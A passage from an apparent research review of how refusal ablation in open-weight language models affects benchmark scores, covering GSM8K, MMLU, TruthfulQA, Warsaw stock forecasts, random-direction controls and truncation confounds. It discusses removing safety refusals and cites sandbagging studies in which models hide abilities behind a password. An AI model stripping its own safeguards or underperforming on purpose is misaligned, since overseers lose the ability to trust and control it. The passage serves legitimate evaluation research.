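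The paper also defines success in two incompatible ways. The verbal definition requires the answer to a mathematics problem to be one that "is numerically correct and given in the format we prescribe", while the formula counts any response that isn't a refusal. Under the verbal definition, every successful answer would be correct, so A would always be 100% and no method could show a loss. The reported losses must therefore have been calculated with the formula, or some version of it that doesn't require a correct answer.

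It is unclear how answers in the wrong format are scored. Suppose the 70B model refuses 20 of 100 questions, answers 60 correctly in the required format, 10 correctly in another format, and 10 incorrectly. If the badly formatted answers count as unanswered, A is 60 out of 70 and the loss is 9%. If they count as answered and wrong, A is 60 out of 80 and the loss is 20%. Part of a reported loss may therefore come from failure to follow the format.

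### Carrying the design over to ablation

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) come closest to running this design with an ablation. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, to refuse questions about hazardous biology, then ablated directions associated with that training.

| Test | Original | Trained to refuse | After ablation |
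|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 64.4% | 27.9% | 50.7% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 49.7% | 46.7% |

Ablation recovered 22.8 of the 36.5 points (62%) lost on the biology questions. The evaluators took the most probable option as the model's answer, so none of these changes can come from the model answering more often. At first sight, this is strong evidence that ablating refusal can restore performance itself.

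But the training taught the model to avoid correct answers as well as to refuse, because it paired each hazardous question with a refusal as the preferred reply and the correct option as the rejected one. Ablation may have restored the score by undoing that part of the training. This experiment can't show whether ordinary safety training has a similar effect on harmless coding or mathematics questions.

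Further training on unrelated material fully restored the biology score, so the knowledge had survived and the 13.7 points still missing after ablation were recoverable. Without a known baseline, an experimenter might have mistaken 50.7% for the model's full ability. The MMLU results also differ from those of the neutral tests by Nikolić and colleagues. Here, learning to refuse lowered the score on a broad test by 8.4 points, and ablation lowered it by another 3.0.

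Studies of sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by answering badly, have used known baselines while changing activations in other ways. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven models trained to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. A change to the activations restored as much of the hidden ability as fine-tuning did. In models that had learned to hide the ability through reinforcement learning, it recovered 95% to 101%. An earlier benchmark had reported that this general approach failed, so the result seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

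How easily a hidden ability can be recovered also depends on how the model learned to hide it. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) compares four ways of making a model underperform, including an instruction and a fine-tuned password. One of them spreads the effect over many layers, so changing one direction in one layer isn't enough to undo it. Therefore, even if an artificial refusal is easy to undo, a refusal from a developer's safety training may not be. The study also repeats each kind of training five times with different random seeds, which would be a sensible precaution with induced refusals too.

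No study published since 2025 appears to have induced refusal on questions with known answers, ablated it, and measured answering and accuracy separately. Carleo and colleagues come close in one respect, because their study of coding models recorded whether each reply was a refusal, whether it contained complete code and whether the syntax was valid. But they relied on refusals the models already had, so there is no score for the same prompts with the original model willing to answer.

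The experiment would need four sets of results on the same questions. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Answered, of 1,000 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 940 |
| Original, with the same ablation | 1,000 | 860 |
| Trained to refuse | 50 | 47 |
| Trained to refuse, then ablated | 950 | 850 |

The last two rows show a rise from 4.7% to 85.0%, but comparison with the top row shows that the model still ended up 90 correct answers short of where it began. Ablating the original model, which had no refusals to remove, reduced its correct answers by 80, so most of the shortfall is probably collateral damage from ablation. The 50 remaining refusals could account for the other 10. A random-direction control on the refusing model would show whether disturbing it in any way also restores the answers.

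GSM8K is better suited to measuring losses than gains, because a model that starts at 94% can improve by at most 6 points. Harder problems are a better test of whether ablation improves on the original model's answers. The 70B model starts at 44.5% on level 5 of MATH, so its score has plenty of room to rise or fall.

SPY Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich, has already published Llama 3.1 models that refuse mathematics or biology in its online collection *Models and dataset used in paper "The Jailbreak Tax"*. For refusals that come from ordinary safety training, researchers could run an original and an ablated model on both EvilMath and UnicornMath. A drop on UnicornMath after ablation would point to collateral damage, because nothing in those questions should trigger a refusal in either model. If the ablated model still did worse on EvilMath than on UnicornMath, the alarming words in EvilMath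 would be affecting its answers even after the refusals had gone.

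## Checking ordinary benchmarks for damage from the ablation

Experimenters can look for collateral damage without writing a special set of questions like UnicornMath. They usually run the original and ablated models on standard benchmarks that seldom provoke refusals. Ending refusals can't raise the score much there, and a clear fall suggests that the ablation has damaged something.

In chat models that answer directly, most of the ablations described below changed scores on general knowledge, science and common sense by two points or less. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, lost considerably more. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, fell every time, and at least part of that drop seems to come from the models being less cautious.

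### Thirteen models before and after

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ablated refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each original and ablated model on six benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science questions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and a 400-question subset of HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene). The table summarises the changes in percentage points.

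| Benchmark | Average change | Largest fall | Largest rise | Models that fell, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 | +0.2 | 9 |
| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.7 | 9 |
| WinoGrande | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 | 8 |
| HellaSwag subset | 0.0 | −2.5 | +3.2 | 7 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 | +1.5 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −5.9 | none | 13 |

Outside TruthfulQA, Arditi and colleagues could not distinguish most of the changes from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande. Two larger Qwen models lost at most 1.0 point on either MMLU or GSM8K, so a small loss in one model doesn't guarantee a small loss in others from the same family.

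Changes that are individually within noise can still show an effect when taken together. Across MMLU, ARC, WinoGrande and GSM8K, 36 of the 52 scores fell after ablation, 15 rose and one stayed the same. If ablation had no effect, rises and falls should be about equally common. The 52 results aren't independent, because the same questions and related models recur, but the imbalance suggests that ablation lowers scores by a few tenths of a point on average.

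Arditi and colleagues tested for damage using the settings of a public leaderboard, which compare the probabilities of fixed options on every benchmark except GSM8K. The models could not refuse on those benchmarks, so ending refusals could not raise their scores and hide a loss of ability. But the settings also omitted the formatting that normally marks a conversation, so these tests could miss damage that appears only in chat.

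The researchers partly covered this gap by measuring how well each model predicted the next word of various texts. On ordinary web text, prediction became slightly worse in seven models and slightly better in six. On chat replies that the original model had written, prediction became worse in all 13. The second result is hard to interpret because a model is good at predicting its own words, and almost any change to it would make those predictions worse.

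### Which differences are noise

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found that one ablation lowered Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score from 70.89% to 52.08%, a loss of 18.81 points. Readers can judge this and other changes against the study's standard errors, which are about 0.4 points on MMLU and HellaSwag and about 1.3 points on GSM8K, which has far fewer questions.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If the two errors are independent, its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 0.6 points on MMLU and 1.8 on GSM8K. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% limits:

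- about 1.1 points for a change on MMLU or HellaSwag
- about 3.6 points for a change on GSM8K

Changes smaller than these could easily be due to chance. The loss of 18.81 points is about ten standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. Some of the loss could be due to formatting, because Young matched answers strictly. Two other ablations of the same model changed its GSM8K score by +1.51 and −0.38 points, both small enough to be chance. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. These two ablations are evidence against a strong version of that idea, unless they also left more of the refusals in place.

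Qwen 7B's 6.3-point loss on GSM8K exceeds the same limits, but Llama 3 8B's 1.6-point loss does not. A paired test on the individual questions would detect smaller changes, but published tables usually give only totals.

A result within noise does not rule out damage, because a GSM8K check with limits of 3.6 points can easily miss a true loss of 3 points. That loss would be nearly as large as the whole gain from single-direction ablation in the experiment on small models and security tasks, which was 4 points. To rule out damage of that size, an experimenter needs a larger benchmark or a paired comparison. The limits also cover only the choice of questions. Young made each ablated model once, and a second attempt with the same method might have damaged the model more or less.

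### What removing a random direction adds

If a benchmark score stays the same after refusal ablation, the ablation may have done little damage, or the benchmark may be insensitive to the damage. A drop in the score may be specific to the refusal direction, though any similar disturbance might have caused it. A random-direction control directly helps distinguish the two explanations for a drop and, less obviously, also helps interpret an unchanged score.

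Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used this control on six models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points in every model, whether they ablated the refusal direction or random ones. A large MMLU loss specific to refusal ablation is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible, because a model could lose 2 points from refusal ablation and none from the control without exceeding that limit.

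Nguyen and colleagues mainly studied whether a model can recognise that someone else wrote the beginning of its previous reply, and their main results show how much can change while MMLU stays flat. After each reply, they asked the model whether it had meant to say that. They then took the share of normal replies that the model said it had intended and subtracted the same share for replies with a planted opening. A larger gap means the model distinguished the two better.

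Refusal ablation reduced the gap to within 6 points of zero in all six models. In Qwen3-14B, the gap had been 74 points on the prompts where the planted opening changed whether the model refused. Ablating random directions, averaged over ten draws, also narrowed the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-14B it did so about as much as ablating the refusal direction. Ablating directions with no particular connection to refusal therefore changed how the models described their own replies, while MMLU scores hardly changed.

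For Gemma-3-12B, the researchers found no refusal direction that met their limit on changes to harmless behaviour. They concluded that ablating the direction they used removed a substantial amount of harmless behaviour along with refusal. The model's MMLU score still stayed within 2.1 points of the original, so MMLU seems to be poor at detecting this kind of damage.

The control may also be too weak. A model's activations at each point consist of thousands of numbers, and a random direction usually captures very little of their variation. With 4,096 numbers, the average share is 1 in 4,096, or about 0.02%. Experimenters choose the refusal direction because activations differ along it, so removing it probably disturbs the model more. A fairer control would remove directions that carry as much variation as the refusal direction but are unrelated to refusal. Kaya applied the same principle by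 using random rounding errors of the same size as the real ones.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) ablated refusal in four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Three had learned to reason by imitating the output of a larger model, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, through reinforcement learning. Scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, so a model that started at 60% would end between 57% and 42%.

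These losses are much larger than most in the 2024 table, perhaps partly because the reasoning is longer. An MMLU question requires a single choice, while a hard mathematics problem may require dozens of correct steps. Suppose ablation adds a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake at each step. A one-step question would lose 0.5% of its accuracy, but a 50-step problem would lose about 22%, because 0.995^50 is about 0.78. This is only an illustration, since real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. Some of the loss could also come from truncation if an ablated model writes longer answers.

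Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude instead that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. In their tests, ablation also suppressed refusals less reliably in reasoning models. The lower scores fit both their explanation and the explanation that reasoning is fragile. Ablating random directions and running the same reasoning benchmarks would help to distinguish the two, since if reasoning is fragile, random ablations should lower scores too.

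An unchanged MMLU score after ablation is weak evidence that a reasoning model can still write a long proof or repair a large program. The check should also include harmless problems that require about as much reasoning as the task of interest.

### TruthfulQA: lost knowledge or lost caution

TruthfulQA contains questions that many people would answer falsely, such as whether juice fasts can detoxify the body. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option for that question is that no scientific evidence shows this, and the wrong options begin with "Yes". The model cannot refuse in this version.

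TruthfulQA scores nevertheless fell in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. If rises and falls were equally likely and the models independent, the probability of all 13 falling would be 1 in 8,192. The researchers note that the questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model to stop refusing lowered its TruthfulQA score.

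One of their examples suggests that the ablated Llama 3 8B kept the relevant fact but became more willing to go along with the question. Asked why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships, the original model rejected the premise and explained that no conclusive evidence supports it. The ablated model also said that there was no definitive proof, but then offered reasons why governments might hide the truth, such as avoiding panic. The ablated Llama 3 70B, asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, replied that none exists and set out the evidence for a round Earth. These two selected replies show that knowledge can survive ablation, but not how much of the average fall comes from lost caution.

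A 2026 test found the same pattern in a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. An experimenter compared the original with a publicly released ablated version that users had downloaded more than 200,000 times. MMLU fell by 0.66 points, from 84.44% to 83.78%, which is within noise by the limits above. TruthfulQA's MC1 score, the share of questions on which the model gives the best answer the highest probability, fell by 5.75 points. Its MC2 score fell by 6.87 points. MC2 is the share of probability that the model gives to true answers, so it can fall even when the model's first choice stays the same.

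TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the fall in MC1 means the ablated model chose the best answer on 47 fewer questions. This is unlikely to be chance, because a net loss of 47 would be significant at the 5% level in a paired test even if as many as 500 answers had changed between right and wrong.

The release's publisher had described it as a crude proof of concept, and the experimenter predicted that poor implementation would explain about three quarters of the loss. To test this, the experimenter made a second ablated version more carefully, with a check that limited changes to the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. All three models then took TruthfulQA again under identical conditions. (The software differed from the first test, so the MC2 figures are slightly different.)

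| | Original | Released ablation | More careful ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 40.27% | 34.52% | 35.25% |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 58.36% | 51.34% | 52.20% |
| Refusals of 39 harmful prompts | 35 | 7 | 0 |

The careful version recovered only 6 of the 47 lost answers on MC1 and 0.86 of the 7.02 points lost on MC2, so the prediction was wrong. It refused less often than the released version, so its small advantage can't come from leaving more refusals in place.

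The experimenter concluded that about 88% of the MC2 loss is intrinsic to ablating refusal in this model, which is a stronger claim than the results support. Both versions used the same general technique, and the comparison had no random-direction control, so it can't show whether an equally large change unrelated to refusal would have lowered MC2 as much. It makes sense that a check on harmless prompts offered little protection. If those prompts seldom contain a false premise, an ablation can pass the check and still make the model worse at challenging false premises.

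A few additional tests would help to separate lost knowledge from lost caution:

- Ask for the same facts in neutral words, such as "What does the evidence say about juice fasts?" A model that answers correctly still has the knowledge. One that now gets the neutral question wrong may have lost it.
- Include questions to which the correct answer is "yes" and the popular misconception is "no". If the ablated model improves on these while falling on the others, it has become more inclined to agree.
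- Compare the fall with scores on facts that have no popular misconception attached. The small changes on MMLU already make a general loss of knowledge unlikely in most of these models.

Lost caution is a real problem for someone who wants accurate information, because the ablated model may repeat a false belief that the original would have corrected. In tests of coding or mathematics, it matters mainly when the task contains a false premise. For instance, a model asked to repair a vulnerability that doesn't exist should say so, but a more agreeable model may invent one.

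If refusing and challenging false premises depend on some of the same mechanisms, it is debatable whether the TruthfulQA loss counts as collateral damage. Reporting it separately from MMLU and GSM8K avoids having to settle that question. An average over all the benchmarks would mix a consistent change in behaviour with several scores that hardly moved.

### What a flat score can hide

A benchmark of questions that models don't refuse can't show what happened on the questions a model used to refuse. Kim and Kim's training experiment illustrates this, although it compared two ways of training base models and involved no ablation. Removing the stock refusals from the training examples raised Mistral-7B's compliance with safe XSTest questions from 49% to 75%, and with OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming words, from 55% to 77%. Its average over six general benchmarks rose only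 from 47.1% to 47.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, compliance rose by similar amounts and the average fell from 54.1% to 53.3%.

False refusals fell sharply, while average scores on the general benchmarks moved by less than a point. Those averages don't measure how well the models answered the questions they had stopped refusing, because the benchmarks didn't include those questions.

The averages also hide larger changes on individual benchmarks. Llama's fall of almost 6 points on MMLU contributes only about 1 point to an average over six tests. By Young's standard errors, that fall and Mistral's rise of more than 4 points are both far too large for the choice of questions to explain. Separate training runs can differ by more than those standard errors allow for, and the two models moved in opposite directions, so Kim and Kim reasonably conclude that neither kind of training is consistently better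 for general ability. But that particular Llama model still has the lower MMLU score. For the same reason, an ablation study should report each benchmark separately.

Ordinary benchmarks may also test the subjects where damage is least likely. In the 13 models from 2024, the largest and most consistent losses were on TruthfulQA, whose subjects are close to those that models refuse. Security questions are also close to refused subjects, so an ablation could leave school science untouched and still change how a model handles code that mentions an exploit. Unchanged scores on ARC and MMLU don't rule this out, so experimenters should add harmless security questions that the original model reliably answers.

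Damage can also cancel a gain from fewer refusals. Suppose the original model refuses 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 665 of the other 950 right. The ablated model answers all 1,000 and gets 35 of the 50 formerly refused questions right, but only 630 of the other 950, so its total is also 665.

| | Original model | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 950 that both answer | 665 (70.0%) | 630 (66.3%) |
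| Correct among the 50 formerly refused | 0 | 35 (70.0%) |
| Total score | 66.5% | 66.5% |

The total score is identical, although the ablated model scores 3.7 points lower on the questions that both models answer. A refusal rate of 5% is enough to hide this loss. Counting both models' refusals on the benchmark shows how much damage they could hide.

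## Stock-market forecasts, a task no model refuses

Models refuse few questions on standard benchmarks, but measuring the side effects of ablation alone requires a task they never refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), original and ablated models forecast whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over a week. No model refused, yet ablation made the models noticeably more optimistic. One ablated model also seemed to earn more than its original, but only because the market rose in most of the weeks tested.

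### The same evidence for every model

The study covers Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, each in an original and an ablated version. Each of the four versions forecast 60 shares in each of 18 weeks and answered every prompt five times, for a total of 5,400 forecasts per version and 21,600 overall. Each reply had to include a forecast, a confidence level, reasons and a critique of that forecast.

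The original models refused no questions, so removing refusals could not raise their scores. Every reply was in a valid format, so the original and ablated models in each pair answered exactly the same questions, and the selection problem doesn't arise. Any difference within a pair must come from the ablation, the test set-up or chance.

The experimenter tried to rule out the set-up as a cause of differences between the models. Both originals were the developers' official releases, a single publisher had made both ablated versions, and none of the four models was compressed. All four ran on the same software with the same settings. The experimenter also gave every model the same prompt and the same saved background material, which consisted of analysts' briefs and transcripts of debates about each share.

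The experimenter preregistered the main outcome, a change in optimism, in a dated plan before the analysis. Each reply can be measured in so many ways that a few measures would probably differ by chance, and preregistration prevents an experimenter from presenting one of those as the original hypothesis.

### Why a week counts as one observation

The 21,600 forecasts contain much less information than 21,600 independent forecasts would. All 60 companies are exposed to the same market news in a given week, and the five replies about a company answer the same prompt, so one unusual week can shift 300 of a model's 5,400 forecasts together. The study's bootstrap therefore resamples whole weeks, as Han's resampled whole templates.

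Suppose the gap in optimism between an original model and its ablated version has a week-to-week standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the average gap over 18 weeks is then 8/√18, or about 1.9 points. Treating all the forecasts as independent would give about 1.0 point and make the confidence interval only about half as wide as it should be.

The error can be larger in real tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage.

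Eighteen weeks is still a small number. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to analysing grouped data, gives no safe minimum, because 20 groups can be enough in very favourable cases and 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones. The Warsaw data are favourable in one respect, because every week contains the same number of forecasts from each model. But the same 60 companies appear every week, and resampling weeks doesn't cover the uncertainty from the choice of companies. The guide describes a method that groups data by company and by period at once, which would suit these forecasts.

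### More optimism, but no consistent change in confidence

| Change after ablation | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered main outcome |
| Length of justifications | Longer | Longer | Exploratory |
| Words of uncertainty in self-critiques | Fewer | Fewer | Exploratory |
| Stated confidence | Lower | Higher | Not a confirmed prediction |

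The intervals for the first three changes exclude zero in both families. The plan listed justification length as something to report, without predicting whether it would rise or fall.

The result for optimism holds without the bootstrap. In each family, the ablated model was more optimistic than its original in 16 of the 18 weeks. If ablation had no effect and the weeks were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.13% of the time.

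The families' intervals for the change in confidence don't overlap, and the experimenter considers this reversal the most surprising result. However, the ablated models acted about as decisively as the originals, so stated confidence would have misled anyone who used it to judge how decisive a model is.

The experimenter rejects the idea that ablated models simply speak more freely, arguing that there were no refusals to remove and that freer speech should have raised confidence in both model families. The first argument is good evidence against hidden refusals. The second is weaker, because the ablated models in both families did become more optimistic and hedged less in their wording.

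The experimenter also concedes that the models may have become more positive or agreeable in general, which would fit Arditi and colleagues' TruthfulQA results. Forecasts on subjects other than finance would help test this.

The shifts might still come from damage to the models. The experimenter argues that damage would produce noise and broken instruction-following, whereas these shifts went in a consistent direction and the measures of instruction-following held up. In Qwen, those measures were identical before and after ablation. Broken instruction-following is therefore an unlikely cause, but a model that has become worse at weighing evidence may fall back on a habitual answer, and its errors would then lean consistently one way.

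### How saying "up" more often can look like skill

Suppose a model with no forecasting skill predicts "up" for half of all shares, regardless of the evidence. After ablation it predicts "up" for 60% of them, still regardless of the evidence. If 60 of 100 shares rise, the original model correctly predicts 30 of the 60 rises and 20 of the 40 falls. The ablated model correctly predicts 36 rises and 16 falls, so its score increases from 50 to 52.

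| Shares that rise, of 100 | Original, correct | Ablated, correct | Always "up", correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 48 | 40 |

If p is the share of questions whose correct answer is "up", then for models without skill

change in accuracy = (2p − 1) × change in the share of "up" answers

If p is 0.6 and "up" answers increase by 10 points, the gain is 2 points. The gain disappears when rises and falls are equally common and becomes a loss when most shares fall.

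An experimenter can detect real skill by comparing how often the model says "up" for shares that rose and for shares that fell. The ablated model in the example says "up" for 60% of each, so it can't tell them apart. The same arithmetic applies to vulnerability detection. If 70% of the test code is vulnerable, flagging another 10% of the vulnerable code and another 10% of the safe code raises accuracy by 4 points.

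The ablated Gemma's profits follow this pattern. The returns below count a correct forecast as a gain and a wrong one as a loss. The reported averages imply that the Polish market index rose in about 12 of the 18 weeks and fell in about 6. The last three rows combine the first two in different proportions.

| Average weekly return | Original Gemma | Ablated Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rising weeks | −0.04% | +0.57% |
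| Falling weeks | +0.05% | −0.61% |
| 12 rising, 6 falling (about the actual mix) | −0.01% | +0.18% |
| 9 of each | about 0 | −0.02% |
| 6 rising, 12 falling | +0.02% | −0.22% |

The ablated model lost about as much in falling weeks as it gained in rising ones. It had an advantage of roughly 0.19 points a week because there were twice as many rising weeks as falling ones. With the opposite mix, it would have trailed by about 0.24 points. None of the four models beat buying and holding the shares.

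Ablation raised Gemma's optimism by 13.8 points in rising weeks and 9.0 in falling weeks, so its forecasts followed the market's direction slightly better than before. Qwen's optimism rose more in falling weeks (10.3 points) than in rising ones (5.9). With about 12 weeks of one kind and 6 of the other, neither difference is good evidence of a change in skill.

Those figures may also explain why ablation hardly changed Qwen's returns. The ablated model's extra optimism was nearly twice as large in falling weeks as in rising ones, but there were half as many falling weeks, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The experimenter's explanation is that the original Qwen already followed the market closely, which left little for ablation to add.

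Eighteen weeks is too short to rule out a small change in skill, and the experimenter's only economic claim is that none was found. Tests on other markets suggest that forecasters' apparent success often comes from market movements rather than skill. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026) tested TimesFM, a model for forecasting series of numbers, after additional training on share prices. At the longest horizon, it predicted the direction correctly 63.0% of the time on one set of shares and 64.1% on another, but always answering "up" would have scored 71.0% and 65.8%.

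Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, let six language models trade US shares in 91 simulated runs. In the median run, exposure to the market and to broad investment styles accounted for 78% of the return, and the remainder was not statistically significant in any run. The models' decisions also did no better than the same decisions applied to random shares from the same sector on the same day. A similar comparison could show whether the Warsaw models picked the right shares within a week, which the weekly returns can't show.

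### Two faults that came with the downloaded models

In an earlier pilot of the Warsaw study, the ablated model reported low confidence less often than the original, which suggested that ablation removed doubt. The pilot used copies in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, but compressed the original and ablated models differently. With uncompressed models, the ablated Gemma reported more doubt than the original. The experimenter concludes that a study with this mismatch may measure the effect of compression instead of ablation. Compressing both uncompressed models in the same way, and then in different ways, would show whether the mismatch caused the pilot's result.

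Compression can produce differences of the size that ablation studies are meant to detect. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), compression to NVFP4 lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.5 points on one test of logical inference, 1.2 points on MMLU, and only 0.1 points on sorting bank customers' queries.

Even the sample text used to tune the compression can affect benchmark scores. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compressed Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with two methods, using five different text samples for each. The average GSM8K scores were 74.3% and 73.7%. In five of eight such comparisons, changing only the sample could reverse which method scored higher.

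The second fault affected the main study. The ablated Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the exact text a model receives. The template garbled the system prompt, so the two Gemma models received different text from the same prompt. The experimenter found the problem by checking the final text token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), then discarded the ablated model's forecasts and collected them again with the original model's template.

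In a study of refusals, a faulty template could be even more misleading. Llama 2 refused far fewer safe questions when Röttger and colleagues removed its system prompt. A template that damaged or dropped the system prompt might therefore reduce refusals by itself, and an experimenter would attribute the drop to the ablation.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) found that the official templates for four sizes of one model family added different text before the reply. The study used each size's own template for both the trained and untrained versions of that model, and checked the final prompts before testing.

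The Warsaw experimenter suspects that most studies of user-modified models have such faults. Two cases in one research programme can't establish that, but they are good reason to check. Studies that download ablated models, as Li and colleagues did for their security tests, should confirm that both versions receive identical text, and should either compress both in the same way or compress neither.

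### Whether another disturbance would do the same

Ablation is the most likely cause of the differences that remain after these faults are corrected. But the study reports no random-direction control, so the added optimism may not be specific to ablating refusal.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports such a control for 48 moral-judgement questions. Ablating refusal lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 60%, or 7 fewer correct answers, while random ablations of the same size left it at about 75%. Accuracy rose from 75% to 79% in an OLMo model and fell from 87.5% to 81% in a Qwen model, but random ablations produced equally large changes in those models.

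The researchers also ablated the Llama model at half strength. It still refused 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the moral questions had dropped by 8 points. Side effects can therefore appear before refusals have fallen much, so finding few changes in refusals doesn't show that the rest of the model is intact.

The Warsaw results also come from one publisher's ablations, one language (Polish) and one assigned role. Testing ablated versions from a second publisher would show whether the optimism depends on how the ablation was done. All 21,600 forecasts are public, so other researchers can check the analysis, but they can't run new models on the same evidence because the background material hasn't been released.

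## Scores that move with answer length, format and refusal labels

The program that scores replies can make the original and ablated models' scores differ even if both models receive identical text. It may mark a correct answer wrong because the reply stopped too early or put the number in the wrong place. It may also count a reply as a refusal although it contains an answer. If ablation changes the length or wording of replies, these errors affect the two models unequally.

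### Sixteen small gains on GSM8K

In 2026, an independent tester compared Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a reasoning model with about 4.5 billion parameters, with 23 modified versions released by other people. The tester's unreviewed report, Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, states in its summary that 15 of the 23 versions beat the original on GSM8K under strict answer matching. The summary also states that ablation can improve mathematics because it shortens the model's chains of reasoning.

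In the full table, 16 versions scored above the original, which solved 1,147 of the 1,319 problems (87.0%). They solved between 2 and 27 more problems than the original, a gain of about 0.2 to 2 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could easily produce any one of these gains. Two versions with identical weights differed by 6 problems, and four of the 16 gains are no larger than that.

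All 23 comparisons use the same single run of the original, so luck could still explain why 16 versions scored higher. If that run came out a point too low, most versions with unchanged ability would appear to beat it. Running the original several times would test this. Two of the 16 aren't refusal ablations, by the tester's own classification. They refused about as many harmful requests as the original, yet each solved 3 more problems.

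The evidence for shorter reasoning is weak. The original's written answers averaged 331 characters, and half of the 16 higher-scoring versions wrote longer answers than that. No version returned an empty answer, so there is no sign that reasoning used up the space for a reply. Abliterlitics doesn't report the length of the hidden reasoning on GSM8K. It does for harmful requests, where all 23 versions produced longer reasoning than the original, probably because the original often stopped early to refuse.

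I would therefore treat the explanation as untested for this model. But the mechanism is real, and the same tester's work on other models shows how large its effect can be.

### Answers that stop at the limit

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may write. A reply that reaches the limit is truncated, even mid-sentence. If it stops before the final line with the answer, the scoring program marks it wrong, so a model that writes less can score higher without reasoning any better.

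Suppose the original and ablated models can each solve 90 of 100 problems when their answers can be as long as needed. A length limit cuts off 20 of the original's answers, including 15 that would have been right. The ablated model writes shorter answers, so the same limit cuts off only 4 of them, including 3 that would have been right.

| | Original | Ablated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
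| Cut-off answers counted as wrong | 75 of 100 (75%) | 87 of 100 (87%) | +12 |
| Cut-off answers left out | 75 of 80 (94%) | 87 of 96 (91%) | −3 |
| Limit raised until every answer finishes | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 0 |

Counting cut-off answers as wrong creates an apparent gain, and leaving them out creates an apparent loss. The loss is another case of the selection problem, because the models finish different sets of problems. Shorter answers can raise the score by at most the share of the original model's answers that the limit cut off, which is 20 points here. The refusal rate sets the same kind of maximum for gains from fewer refusals.

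In a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, on a model page hosted by FriendliAI, a short limit on answer length exaggerated the gain from ablation. The tester first used the software's default limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 53% of the original model's GSM8K answers, often because the model had filled the space with remarks about how it would approach the task. The original scored 34.5% and one ablated version scored 60.3%, an apparent gain of about 26 points. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, they scored 83.9% and 91.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

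The tester calls the remaining 8-point gain genuine. It may be, but some of it could also come from truncation, because the page doesn't give the share of GSM8K answers that still reached the higher limit. Dropping the cut-off answers from the first run would not have given the same result as rerunning the test with that limit. In the first run, the original model finished 47% of its answers and scored 34.5% overall, which is about 73% of the finished answers. That is well below the 83.9% it scored on all answers in the second run.

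Truncation can also hide damage. The tester's experiment on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, also hosted by FriendliAI, used a limit of 2,048 tokens from the start. That limit still cut off about 14% of the original's answers, compared with 2.2% for one damaged version that wrote much less. The original scored 74.3% and the damaged version 68.8%, a loss of 5.5 points.

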